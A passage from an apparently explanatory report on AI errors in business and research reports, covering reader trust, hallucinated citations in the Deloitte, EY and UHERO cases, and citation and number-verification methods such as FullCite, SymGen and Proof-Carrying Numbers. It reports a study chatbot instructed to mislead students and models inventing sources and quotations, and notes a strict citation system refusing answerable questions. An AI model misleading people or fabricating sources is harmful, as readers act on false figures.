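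| Fifth question | Feedback | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of, and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of, and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not lose trust in the chatbot after four wrong answers in a row. (The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.) Trust started high and fell only when students received evidence of mistakes. In the second experiment, students who had talked to the unreliable chatbot rated it as wrong more often than other students rated the reliable one, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but they followed its advice just as often.

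Even without feedback, people who already know something about a subject can resist some false claims. In the second experiment, the students' first conversation was about a question they felt sure of. When the chatbot disagreed with them in that conversation, it won them over 88% of the time if it was right and 54% of the time if it was wrong. The same should be true of reports, where a sales director is more likely than an outside investor to notice an odd figure for unit sales.

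Nobody has instructed the model to mislead in an ordinary report, as they had in this experiment. The chatbot was also more persuasive in conversation. In the third experiment, it persuaded 42% of students when it discussed the question with them and 17% when it only stated an answer. A figure in a report is more like the stated answer. But those students already had an answer they were sure of, and someone reading a report to find out how much revenue fell usually doesn't.

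If trust falls only when someone notices an error, readers' trust in a report is poor evidence of its accuracy. Suppose a team issues the 40-figure report every month, each figure is still 99% reliable, errors are independent, and readers notice one wrong figure in four. Over a year, about 4.8 of the 480 published figures will be wrong. There is a 70% chance that readers notice at least one, but they will miss about 3.6 of the errors and may act on them. Readers may notice even fewer than one in four. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without verifying it, and a citation can reassure a reader who never opens it.

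The argument about discredited reports therefore covers only the errors that readers catch, which reduce the team's credibility, possibly by more than they should. An error that nobody catches leaves that credibility intact but harms whoever uses the figure. The team thus has an incentive not to publish its error rate, since doing so would lower trust in the short run. Still, regular feedback allowed Jones's students to tell a good adviser from a bad one. A team could provide such feedback by checking a random sample of figures after each report and telling readers how many were wrong.

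### Can an explanation repair trust?

Martell and colleagues also compared three ways of restoring trust. Participants saw the model's confidence scores, read an explanation of what the system could do, or could give feedback and had some control. Trust recovered at the same pace in all three groups, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Han and Ko (2026) report a more encouraging result from digital financial advice. Their 294 participants built up trust in the first round, met a single error in the second, and reached a repair stage in the third. A brief explanation after the error restored 79–92% of the lost trust, satisfaction and reliance. People who knew more about finance recovered 15–20% more.

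The two results conflict less than they seem to. Martell and colleagues gave every participant one of the remedies, so they could compare the remedies with each other but not with doing nothing. All three may have helped equally, or none may have helped. The explanations also differed. Martell and colleagues' explanation described the system in general, while Han and Ko's followed the error. An account of what went wrong may reassure people more than a general description. With 68 people in three groups, Martell and colleagues could also have missed a modest difference.

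The explanation also may not account for all of the 79–92%. Martell's participants regained some trust as they saw more correct answers, and Han and Ko's may have too. But Han and Ko report that the explanation changed how trust moved from round to round, so it probably had some effect of its own.

Han and Ko suggest that financial firms aim to restore at least 80% of lost trust. This target is questionable because a firm could meet it with a reassuring explanation and leave the fault in place. Customers are worse off if they regain their trust in a system that is no more reliable than before. A better explanation would identify the cause, list the other figures the same fault could have affected, and give the result of checking them. That would address the reader's actual problem, which is not knowing which other figures to believe.

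### What errors have cost in practice

In August 2025 a journalist contacted Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte. The report reviewed the system behind the rules that penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The errors found were in its references and its account of a court case, not its figures. According to correspondence the department later released, the report cited two nonexistent works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and that Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, had alerted the media.

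Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, and acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. It assured the department that it stood by the report's findings and recommendations. But in a letter dated 8 September, the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that the errors risked "undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis" and demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and again said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. It also repaid the instalment, according to CFO Dive, which put the original value of the contract at about A$440,000. The errors in the footnotes had led the department to doubt the analysis, as the argument predicts, but it asked for only about 22% of the price back.

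Sometimes a reader can catch a wrong figure without checking a source. EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026, after one investigation found that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinations. AB magazine notes that the report's summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with 30–50% of it unused, while later pages gave more than US$200 billion for the unused points alone. The two statements can't both be right, although the contradiction doesn't prove that an AI wrote either of them.

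In 2026 the University of Hawaiʻi's economic research organisation, UHERO, published a report that favoured more solar power over a proposal to import liquefied natural gas. The utility Hawaiian Electric pointed out that the lead author, the economist Michael Roberts, had mislabelled some of Hawaiian Electric's contracts for solar power with battery storage. Roberts issued a correction, which said that contract prices for such projects on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, but they had doubled. Roberts told Hawaii Public Radio that the false claim came from an AI assistant, which had wrongly summarised a Berkeley Lab study (*UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI*, 2026).

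Roberts temporarily withdrew the report in July. According to Civil Beat (2026), Roberts also admitted confusing projected solar prices with actual ones, overstating the cost of the gas project, and making some errors that strengthened the case against gas. The state energy office, HSEO, advised against using the report for major decisions about Oʻahu's electricity system. Its objections included how the report treated reliability and land use, so the AI's mistake caused only part of the damage.

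## What does requiring a citation for every claim achieve?

Developers often try to prevent errors by requiring the model to cite a source for every claim. This makes claims quicker to check. For example, a link to the right page of the Berkeley Lab study might have helped Michael Roberts catch the false claim about solar prices before publication. But a cited source may not support the claim, and how often it does depends partly on how the system produces its citations.

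### Three ways to produce cited prose

The simplest way to get citations is to have the model cite as it writes. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question and five numbered 100-word passages, and told it to put the number of a supporting passage after each statement. The model generates this number like any other token, so the cited passage may be unrelated to the statement.

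Another way is to have the model write a draft without citations, then use software to attach to each statement the stored passage that matches it best. Gao and colleagues did this with answers that ChatGPT had written from memory. These answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as those in which ChatGPT cited as it wrote (38.3% compared with 40.4%), but the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6%. A passage can closely resemble a statement without supporting it, especially if the model wrote the statement without access to the passage.

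Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, made the model choose its evidence before writing anything:

1. The model copies out the relevant spans of the source documents. Software searches the documents for each span and drops any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time, using the next group of spans and the sentences it has already written.

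In the last step, the probability of the next sentence is p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁ … sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), where s₁ … sᵢ are the sentences so far and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of spans. That group becomes the sentence's citation. As with retrieval, the spans influence the sentence, but it can still include content that isn't in them.

Slobodkin and colleagues tested a version that merges the last two steps against Gao's method of citing while writing. Both used Google's Gemini, and human annotators checked the results.

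| | Method | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Cite while writing | 87.6% | 59 |
| Answers to questions | Select first | 94.4% | 35 |
| Summaries of several documents | Cite while writing | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summaries of several documents | Select first | 79.9% | 22 |

Selecting spans first made checking much faster because the citations were shorter. In the question-answering test, they averaged 48 tokens per sentence, against 2,153 for the method that cites whole documents. A whole document is also more likely to contain the support somewhere, so the lower score for summaries is weaker evidence against selecting first than it appears. Of the 109 sentences that annotators rejected, about 42% had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. The model still had access to the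 text around its chosen spans and had used details from it. Selecting first also requires several calls to the model, which makes it slower and more expensive.

### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (September 2025). They tested four kinds of method for each approach, nearly all with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that adding citations afterwards consistently covers more of the relevant sources but is less precise.

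The table gives their results for the most elaborate method of each kind. The citation score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of the citations given that were right, and recall R is the share of the right citations that were given.

| Test | While writing: score | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: score | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
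| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

Only the FEVER row shows a clear trade-off. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards was better on both measures, and on scientific papers the two approaches were about equal. It is also unclear what coverage measures. Saxena and colleagues define it as the share of reference citations present in the response, which sounds the same as recall. But on FEVER, they report 88% recall and 27% coverage for citing while writing.

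*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B cited its own answers to ALCE questions with 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. When a smaller model trained for the purpose added citations to the same answers afterwards, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%. Which model adds the citations probably matters more than when it adds them.

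In Saxena's study, human reviewers found at least one citation that was invented or pointed outside the reference collection in 41% of responses written with citations and 37% of those with citations added afterwards. Software can prevent these errors completely.

### What software can guarantee

An instruction to cite is only a request, and a model may not follow it. A citation is structural if software enforces it:

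- The software rejects output that lacks a valid pointer to a passage.
- Pointers can name only the passages supplied.
- Software copies the quoted text from the source, so the model can't alter it. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Matt Yeung named this pattern "Deterministic Quoting".

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes FullCite, a strict system of this kind. The model must follow each claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation. Before the model picks each token, software removes the options that would break the format or misquote the document. If the output still fails, the system retries up to three times, then returns "Cannot answer using provided documents."

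A looser version lets the model write the quotation freely. If the wording is slightly off, software replaces it with the most similar text in the named document, provided the two share at least 70% of their distinct words. For the small model Qwen3-8B on general questions, the match between the quoted evidence and the reference evidence scored 12.8 out of 100 with a prompt alone, 55.1 with the strict version and 61.9 with the looser one. But with Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, the looser version reduced the score from 28.8 to 20.9.

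Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial feature for the company's Claude models. A developer supplies documents and turns citations on. Software splits the documents into sentences, the model writes its citations in a fixed format, and software converts them into pointers and quotations. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the question is what colour the grass is, the answer "green" comes with a pointer to characters 0 to 20 and a copy of the sentence found there.

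Anthropic guaranteed in an earlier version of its documentation that citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. The newer version omits that guarantee but describes the same mechanism. Anthropic also states in a separate guide that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer didn't provide.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation. It tells developers who extract data fields to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the service ensures neither. If a prompt asks for only JSON, a data format for software, the response may contain few or no citations. Developers who want to reject uncited claims therefore have to write their own check.

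Splitting text into sentences suits prose better than tables, so tables need some preparation. A developer could supply each row of the budget table as a separate block, so the model can cite the actual sales without the budget. Any heading such as "in thousands" belongs in a citable block too, because the model can read the feature's optional title and context fields but can't cite them.

A structural citation can't name a book that doesn't exist, so this design would have kept the two invented works out of Deloitte's report if all of its references had come from such a system. But it doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. "A competitor's launch cut unit sales by 8%" could carry a valid pointer to the row for actual sales and quote it exactly, even though the row contains nothing about a competitor.

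### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues created ALCE, the test set in the comparisons above, to measure this kind of support. It uses an entailment model, φ(premise, statement), which gives 1 if the premise entails the statement and 0 otherwise.

**Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement *s* scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(C, *s*) = 1, where C is all its cited passages joined together.

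**Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation *c* scores 1 if its statement *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support *s* alone (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) and the other citations support *s* without it (φ(C without *c*, *s*) = 1).

Suppose a model has three passages:

- A: "The budget was 10,000 units at $50 each."
- B: "The company sold 9,200 units at $52 each."
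- C: "The company opened a warehouse in May."

It writes four statements, which score as follows if the entailment model makes no mistakes.

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sales were 8% below budget | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| The price was $52 | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| A competitor's launch reduced sales | B | 0 | B: 0 |
| Revenue was below budget | None | 0 | None to score |

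Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and citation precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Both citations in the first row count because neither passage supports the 8% alone. C is irrelevant because B gives the price without it. The statement about revenue is true and follows from A and B, but it has no citation, so it scores the same as the one about the invented competitor. Recall therefore measures whether a reader can verify a statement from its citations.

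Partial support gets no credit, so a statement with one unsupported detail has a recall of 0. A citation that supports half of a statement counts as irrelevant if another citation supports all of it. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between full, partial and no support, and found that no automatic measure was best in every comparison.

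A system can also get almost perfect scores on both measures by copying the first passage and citing it, so ALCE scores whether the text is fluent and whether it answers the question too.

### How accurate citations are in practice

Early results were poor. On ALCE's open-ended questions in 2023, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, quote a similar result from a 2023 audit of four search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Zhen and colleagues, who work in the search-optimisation industry, themselves studied four Chinese services and found that nearly 40% of the sources listed contributed nothing to the answer's text.

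Research assistants, which search the web many times and write a long report, are harder to get right. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models research questions from two public sets. Software extracted every citation and fetched the page, and a judge model decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

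| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Readers will miss most of these failures if they only check that the link works or that the page is on the right topic. More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

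The scoring was harsh, so the true rates may be higher. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. Each citation also had to support all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any it wasn't meant to cover. Newer models may also do better, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the main test, well below its predecessor.

Other tests give very different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another, DRACO, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Because these rates depend so much on the questions and the judge, a company should measure its own system on its own documents before relying on any of these figures.

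Some AI research assistants divide the work among several agents, and a claim can lose its source as it passes between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three such systems. In the system with smaller models, agents made up material at every stage. In the two with stronger models, most failures were citation errors by the agent that coordinates the others. A team using strong models should therefore check the finished report, even if its agents' notes were accurate.

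#### Right answers, wrong places

The evidence can be hard to locate even when the model already has the right document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test from Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 41 pages. The models saw the pages as images and had to give, with each answer, the page and the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

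To find which evidence each question needed, software hid one element at a time, such as a paragraph or a table, and asked a strong model the question again. If the model could no longer answer, the element counted as crucial. In the main score, a response passes only if it meets two conditions. A judge must give the answer at least 4 out of 5, and the cited boxes must either match at least 60% of the crucial elements or get a relevance rating of at least 4 from the judge.

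| Model | Average mark for answers (out of 100) | Answer and citation both pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers of all 20 models but often cited the wrong place. Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well but rarely cited the right place. The gap between the columns is not exactly the share of right answers with wrong citations, because one column is an average score and the other a pass rate. Imprecise box boundaries explain little of the gap. They caused only 1–5% of failures, while citations to the wrong page or element caused 35–52%.

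Citing was harder when the evidence was spread over several documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's boxes matched 68.9% of the crucial elements in single-document questions and 55.3% in multi-document questions. Gemini's lead may be partly due to the test's design, since Ma and colleagues used another Gemini model to gather the evidence for the questions.

Part of the problem may be that models have to give locations as coordinates. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly but drew boxes that were blank or cut off the evidence. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) proposes that the model quote the words it relies on and that software find them on the page. The software could then easily detect a quotation that isn't in the document, but not a real quotation from the wrong paragraph.

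### What the requirement costs

A strict rule can make a system refuse questions it could have answered. FullCite failed on about 40% of the questions in one general-knowledge set, even though Yeginbergen and colleagues had tried to remove documents without explicit evidence. In one of their examples, the question was who won the Battle of Philippi in the American Civil War, and the document supplied was a biography of a Union general, Thomas Morris. The biography might help a model remember the answer, but it has no sentence about the winner to quote.

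The models also tended to answer yes/no questions without citing anything. On biomedical yes/no questions, accuracy fell from 81.8 with a prompt alone to 63.9 under the strict version. Yeginbergen and colleagues argue that the higher score is misleading because many of the answers were uncited. That is reasonable if readers need to verify the answers, but the strict version gives fewer correct answers to readers who only want to know whether a drug works. The requirement seemed to help on short factual questions, where overlap with the reference answers was 36.7 when the models didn't have to cite and 52.6 under the gentler version.

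Requiring a citation for every claim can also discourage synthesis. Suppose profit margins fell in all twelve of a company's regions. A sentence that reports this needs twelve passages to support it, but ALCE allows at most three citations per statement. For a model that has to cite every sentence, it is easier to restate one passage at a time and leave the reader to notice the pattern. The model may also not use all of its sources. In FullCite's biomedical test, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents supplied. One remedy is to let a conclusion cite other statements in the same report, each with its own passage, so that a reader can trace the conclusion back to the evidence.

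Statements of absence are even harder to cite. "The table does not mention a competitor" is true and would be useful to the manager who asked about the shortfall, but no row of the table states it. A rule that rejects every claim without a cited passage would delete this sentence, and it could let through the claim about the invented competitor if that claim cited a real row.

A passage can support a claim that something is absent if the passage is a complete list. For instance, a full register of directors supports the claim that someone is not a director. In other cases, the system should cite a search, recording which documents it covered and which terms it used. A reader can repeat the search, though the search may have missed a competitor that the documents call "a new entrant". Developers need to exempt claims that rely on a search from the usual requirement to cite a passage, or the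 model will learn to leave them out.

### When the source is machine-written

A citation can support its claim and still point to a poor source. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. A detector called Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

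| Search engine | Cited sources classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The real share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the real share would be about 23% (16 ÷ 0.686). This estimate is rough because some of the 105 articles may have been written by humans.

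A machine-written page may be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the pages for accuracy. But a page may also contain a figure that another model invented. An answer that repeats the figure and cites the page would be faithful to its evidence and would pass every test of citation recall and precision. Several such pages could repeat the same figure, and a reader who checked three of them would think they had confirmed it independently.

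Restricting citations to documents a company has approved avoids most of this risk, but the company's own archive can have the same problem. If last year's AI-written report contained a wrong figure and is now an approved document, this year's model can repeat the figure and cite the report correctly.

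## Can software stop a model from writing its own figures?

A model that has to cite its sources still writes its own numbers. The 4.5% in the budget sentence could have a valid citation to the budget table and still be wrong. Developers can instead have ordinary software fill in the figures, while the model writes only the words around them. The software copies values exactly and gives the same result every time it repeats a calculation. How many errors this prevents depends on what the model still decides, such as which value to use and what to call it.

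### Calculating with code

The budget table doesn't contain the 4.32%, so software can insert that figure only after something has calculated it. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial calculations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29 of 100 right, and GPT-5 got 49 of 50. Python code got all 100, as expected, because Python had also produced the answer key.

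For a strong model, the gain per figure from using code is small. But at 98% accuracy per figure, a report with 40 calculated figures would be free of errors only 45% of the time, if errors are independent. Code removes this risk with little effort and leaves a formula that an auditor can read.

Developers can write the calculations in advance. *CIFQA* (2026) describes a system for financial questions in which Python programs do all the arithmetic, including interest, day counts and tax deductions. The model interprets the question, plans the steps and phrases the answer. For calculations that nobody anticipated, the model can write a short program for a computer to run. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), a system of this kind made 25 arithmetic errors on a standard set of questions, compared with 208 for a simpler system. Most of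 its remaining errors came from finding or extracting the wrong data. Where the evidence was spread over several tables, it made about as many errors as the simpler system (77 and 76).

A program can also run without errors and calculate the wrong thing. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. One type of question was about the gap between female and male unemployment rates. An answer counted as correct only if the program used the right data and filters and returned the right values in the right unit and layout. Each row below covers 90 attempts at a task.

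| What the model received | Fully correct | Wrong answers among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Also up to two retries, with error messages | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Also up to two retries, without error messages | 76.7% | 20.7% |

Even in the best case, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without any warning. The error messages did not change the share of correct answers. They appeared only when a program failed visibly, and a program that fetches the whole population instead of the labour force runs without an error.

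Some of these errors are more about format than substance. In an earlier run, Necula had not told the model exactly which layout and unit labels the scoring required, and the result with error messages was 23.4 points lower. Necula also turned off the model's extended reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. But the budget table has the same problem, because a program that divides the shortfall by actual revenue will run without an error and return 4.5%.

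One precaution is to calculate each figure twice. Singh and Sharma (2026), in *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, describe a system for company reports that obtains every published figure once through the report's own steps and once through a separate database query. If *a* and *b* are the two results, the system withholds the figure when

|a − b| ÷ max(|a|, |b|) > 0.01

Results of 4.5 and 4.32 differ by 4%, so the shortfall would not appear. A revenue figure $4,000 too high would pass, because it is off by only 0.8%. And if both calculations divide by actual revenue, they will agree on 4.5%. Singh and Sharma acknowledge that the check certifies only that a figure matches its query, not that the business definition behind the query is right. They report no benchmark results, so it's hard to say how many errors the check catches in practice.

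For a report that a company issues every month, it is probably better to have an accountant define "shortfall as a percentage of budget" once and a developer write the formula, so that the model can't use the wrong divisor.

### Putting references in place of numbers

Once software has the figures, it can place them in the right sentences using data references, which are pointers that the model writes where numbers would go. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, call their version SymGen. They give the model the data as a list of named fields and tell it to write a field's name in double braces. The notation resembles Jinja, a language that web developers use to fill in page templates. A parser, software that reads this notation, then replaces each name with the field's value.

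Suppose software has added the calculated figures to the budget table as extra fields. The model might write:

```
Revenue came in {{ shortfall_pct }}% under budget at
${{ actual_revenue }} because a competitor's launch cut unit
sales by {{ units_below_pct }}%; higher prices recovered
${{ price_gain }}.
```

The reader would see "Revenue came in 4.32% under budget at $478,400 because a competitor's launch cut unit sales by 8%; higher prices recovered $18,400." All four figures are now right, and the reader can hover over each one to see which field it came from. The competitor's launch is still there because SymGen doesn't control the words around the figures. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around an accurate reference can be false.

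SymGen also doesn't prevent the model from typing a number directly. A developer could reject every draft with digits outside the braces, though the rule would need exceptions for harmless numbers such as years.

A reference can contain a calculation as well as a field name:

`{{ (budget_revenue - actual_revenue) / actual_revenue * 100 }}`

This uses the wrong divisor, and the parser would calculate it as written, producing 4.5%. But anyone who inspects the reference can see the mistake, which is an advantage over ordinary text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried such calculations on 200 school mathematics problems, after replacing one number in each with a much larger one. GPT-4 solved 64% when it reasoned in words, 75% with calculations in references, and 79.5% when it wrote a complete program. On the original problems, with small numbers, all three methods scored 95%.

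#### How accurate the references were

Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games. The references pointed to the right field 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, they had software search the finished text for each value in the data and link every match to that value's field. These links were right only 35.4% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 46.1% with GPT-4. A game in this dataset has 644 fields on average, and many contain the same small numbers, so a "7" in the text could be one player's rebounds or another's assists.

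A reference should also keep a model from replacing a supplied value with one it remembers, as Llama 4 Scout did with the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this by having a model write obituaries of famous scientists from supplied facts, some of them altered. GPT-3.5 answered questions from each obituary, and its answers matched the supplied facts 71.8% of the time when the obituary was written with references and 69.1% when it was written without them. When the writing model had two examples to follow, the scores were 78.6% with references and 79.3% without. The effect was small at best, though the scores also counted facts that the obituary had left out.

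References can fail in ways that ordinary text can't. In a test, up to 4% of texts contained the word "undefined" where the parser couldn't fill in a reference. In up to 2% of cases, faulty notation made the whole text fail. On questions about companies, most of the faulty notation involved a single field, `50DayMovingAverage`, because the notation doesn't accept a name that begins with a digit. A developer could fix that by renaming the field. These failures are less dangerous than a wrong figure because a reader who sees "undefined" knows that something is missing.

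The requirement lowered GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers to the company questions from 94% to 66%. GPT-4's share fell from 94% to 88%. It fell only to 91% when the model wrote an ordinary answer first and then converted it, which takes about twice as many tokens. There were only 32 questions, so the GPT-4 differences amount to one or two answers. Both models are old, and current ones would presumably handle the notation better.

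#### Whether references helped people check

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also recruited 60 people to check game summaries against a table of statistics. Each person checked four summaries, two of which had references they could hover over. About half of the summaries contained one planted error, which the researchers made by replacing a reference with one to another field that had a slightly different value.

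People took about 20% less time per summary with references (1.98 minutes, compared with 2.50 without). They were no better at finding the errors, but they felt slightly more confident (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44). The lack of improvement in finding errors is disappointing because the planted errors were the kind that references should help expose. In one practice example, a summary gave a player 38 points, and hovering over the number showed it was his team's three-point percentage. Perhaps participants compared values without reading the field names, or perhaps they already found most of the errors without help.

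### Checking each number before the reader sees it

A reader of a SymGen text can't easily tell whether a number without a reference is a problem. Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), a protocol from the World Bank, gives the missing link a meaning. The model still writes the number, but separate software decides whether to mark it as verified. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, specifies a record for every value in the data:

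c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

The record's fields are an identifier, the thing measured, the country or company it describes, the period, the value v\*, its unit u, and other details m, such as the dataset version. Solatorio calls this record a "claim", but "claim record" is clearer because it holds a stored value, not a statement in the text.

If the record for actual revenue has the identifier r2, the model should write `<claim id="r2">478,400</claim>`. The verifier looks up r2 and compares the number in the tag, v̂, with v\*. An application can allow any of four matching rules:

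| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v̂ = v\* | "478,400" for 478,400 |
| Rounding to *d* decimals | round(v̂) = round(v\*), both to *d* decimals | "4.3" for 4.32, with *d* = 1 |
| Alias | v̂ × *s* = v\* for an approved scale *s* | "478.4 thousand" for 478,400, with *s* = 1,000 |
| Tolerance | v̂ is within a set distance of v\*, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 480,000" for 478,400, within 1% |

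The set distance in the last rule is the larger of a fixed amount δ and a fraction ρ of v\*. Every number in the response then has one of three labels:

- **Verified**: the number has a tag and passes. The reader sees a check mark.
- **Flagged**: the number has a tag but fails. The reader sees a warning.
- **Bare**: the number has no tag and appears without a mark.

In the budget sentence, the $478,400 would be Verified. The 4.5% would be Flagged if software had already calculated 4.32% and stored it in a record, and the model had tagged its figure with that record. PCN doesn't calculate such figures, and Solatorio leaves them to future work, so in practice the 4.5% might well be Bare. The competitor's launch would have no label because it isn't a number. Solatorio warns that readers may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer.

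#### What the theorem proves

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. The most important is soundness, which means that if the software labels a tagged number as Verified, there is a record against which the number passes one of the rules the application allows.

The proof is short because the verifier gives the label only after finding a matching record. A model therefore can't earn the label by inventing a number or by writing "verified" beside it. But the theorem shows only that a number matches a record, not that the record is true or that the number suits its sentence. The theorem's value also depends on how strict the rules are.

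The rounding rule is less strict than it looks, because it rounds both numbers. Solatorio's example is the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which was 5.7%. To zero decimals, 5.7 rounds to 6, so "6%" passes, as it should under that rule. But 6.4 also rounds to 6, so "6.4%" gets a check mark too. Every number from 5.5 to just under 6.5 would pass. The remedy is to round only the record and require

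v̂ = round(v\*)

Then 6 passes and 6.4 fails. Rounding both sides can make the result depend on the programming language. Rounded to a whole number, the 4.32% in the budget example becomes 4. Python's built-in function also rounds the wrong figure, 4.5, to 4, so it would pass, while JavaScript's rounds it to 5, so it would fail.

The alias rule has a similar gap. The tolerance rule requires a word such as "about", but the alias formula does not require the word "thousand", so as written it would match "$478.4" to a record of $478,400. Llama 3.3 70B lost so many marks to this kind of error in FAITH, the test with hidden figures from annual reports. A careful implementation might still catch the error, because the verifier is supposed to convert the number to the record's unit first.

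A stricter rule can flag figures that have been correctly rounded. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database held the Philippine growth rate as 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact rule flagged it. Readers who see many such warnings may start to ignore them.

#### A verified number beside the wrong label

The verifier compares values but doesn't interpret the words around them. If the model writes "The budget was `<claim id="r2">478,400</claim>`", the number matches its record and gets a check mark, even though $478,400 was the actual revenue.

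Something similar happened in a live test of FinVeriQA, which checks its numbers differently. Its software puts every calculated figure in a set of notes and rejects a draft that cites a nonexistent note or contains a number that isn't in the notes. The model gets one more attempt, and if that fails too, the software prints a fixed text built from the notes. This is stricter than PCN, which displays unverified numbers.

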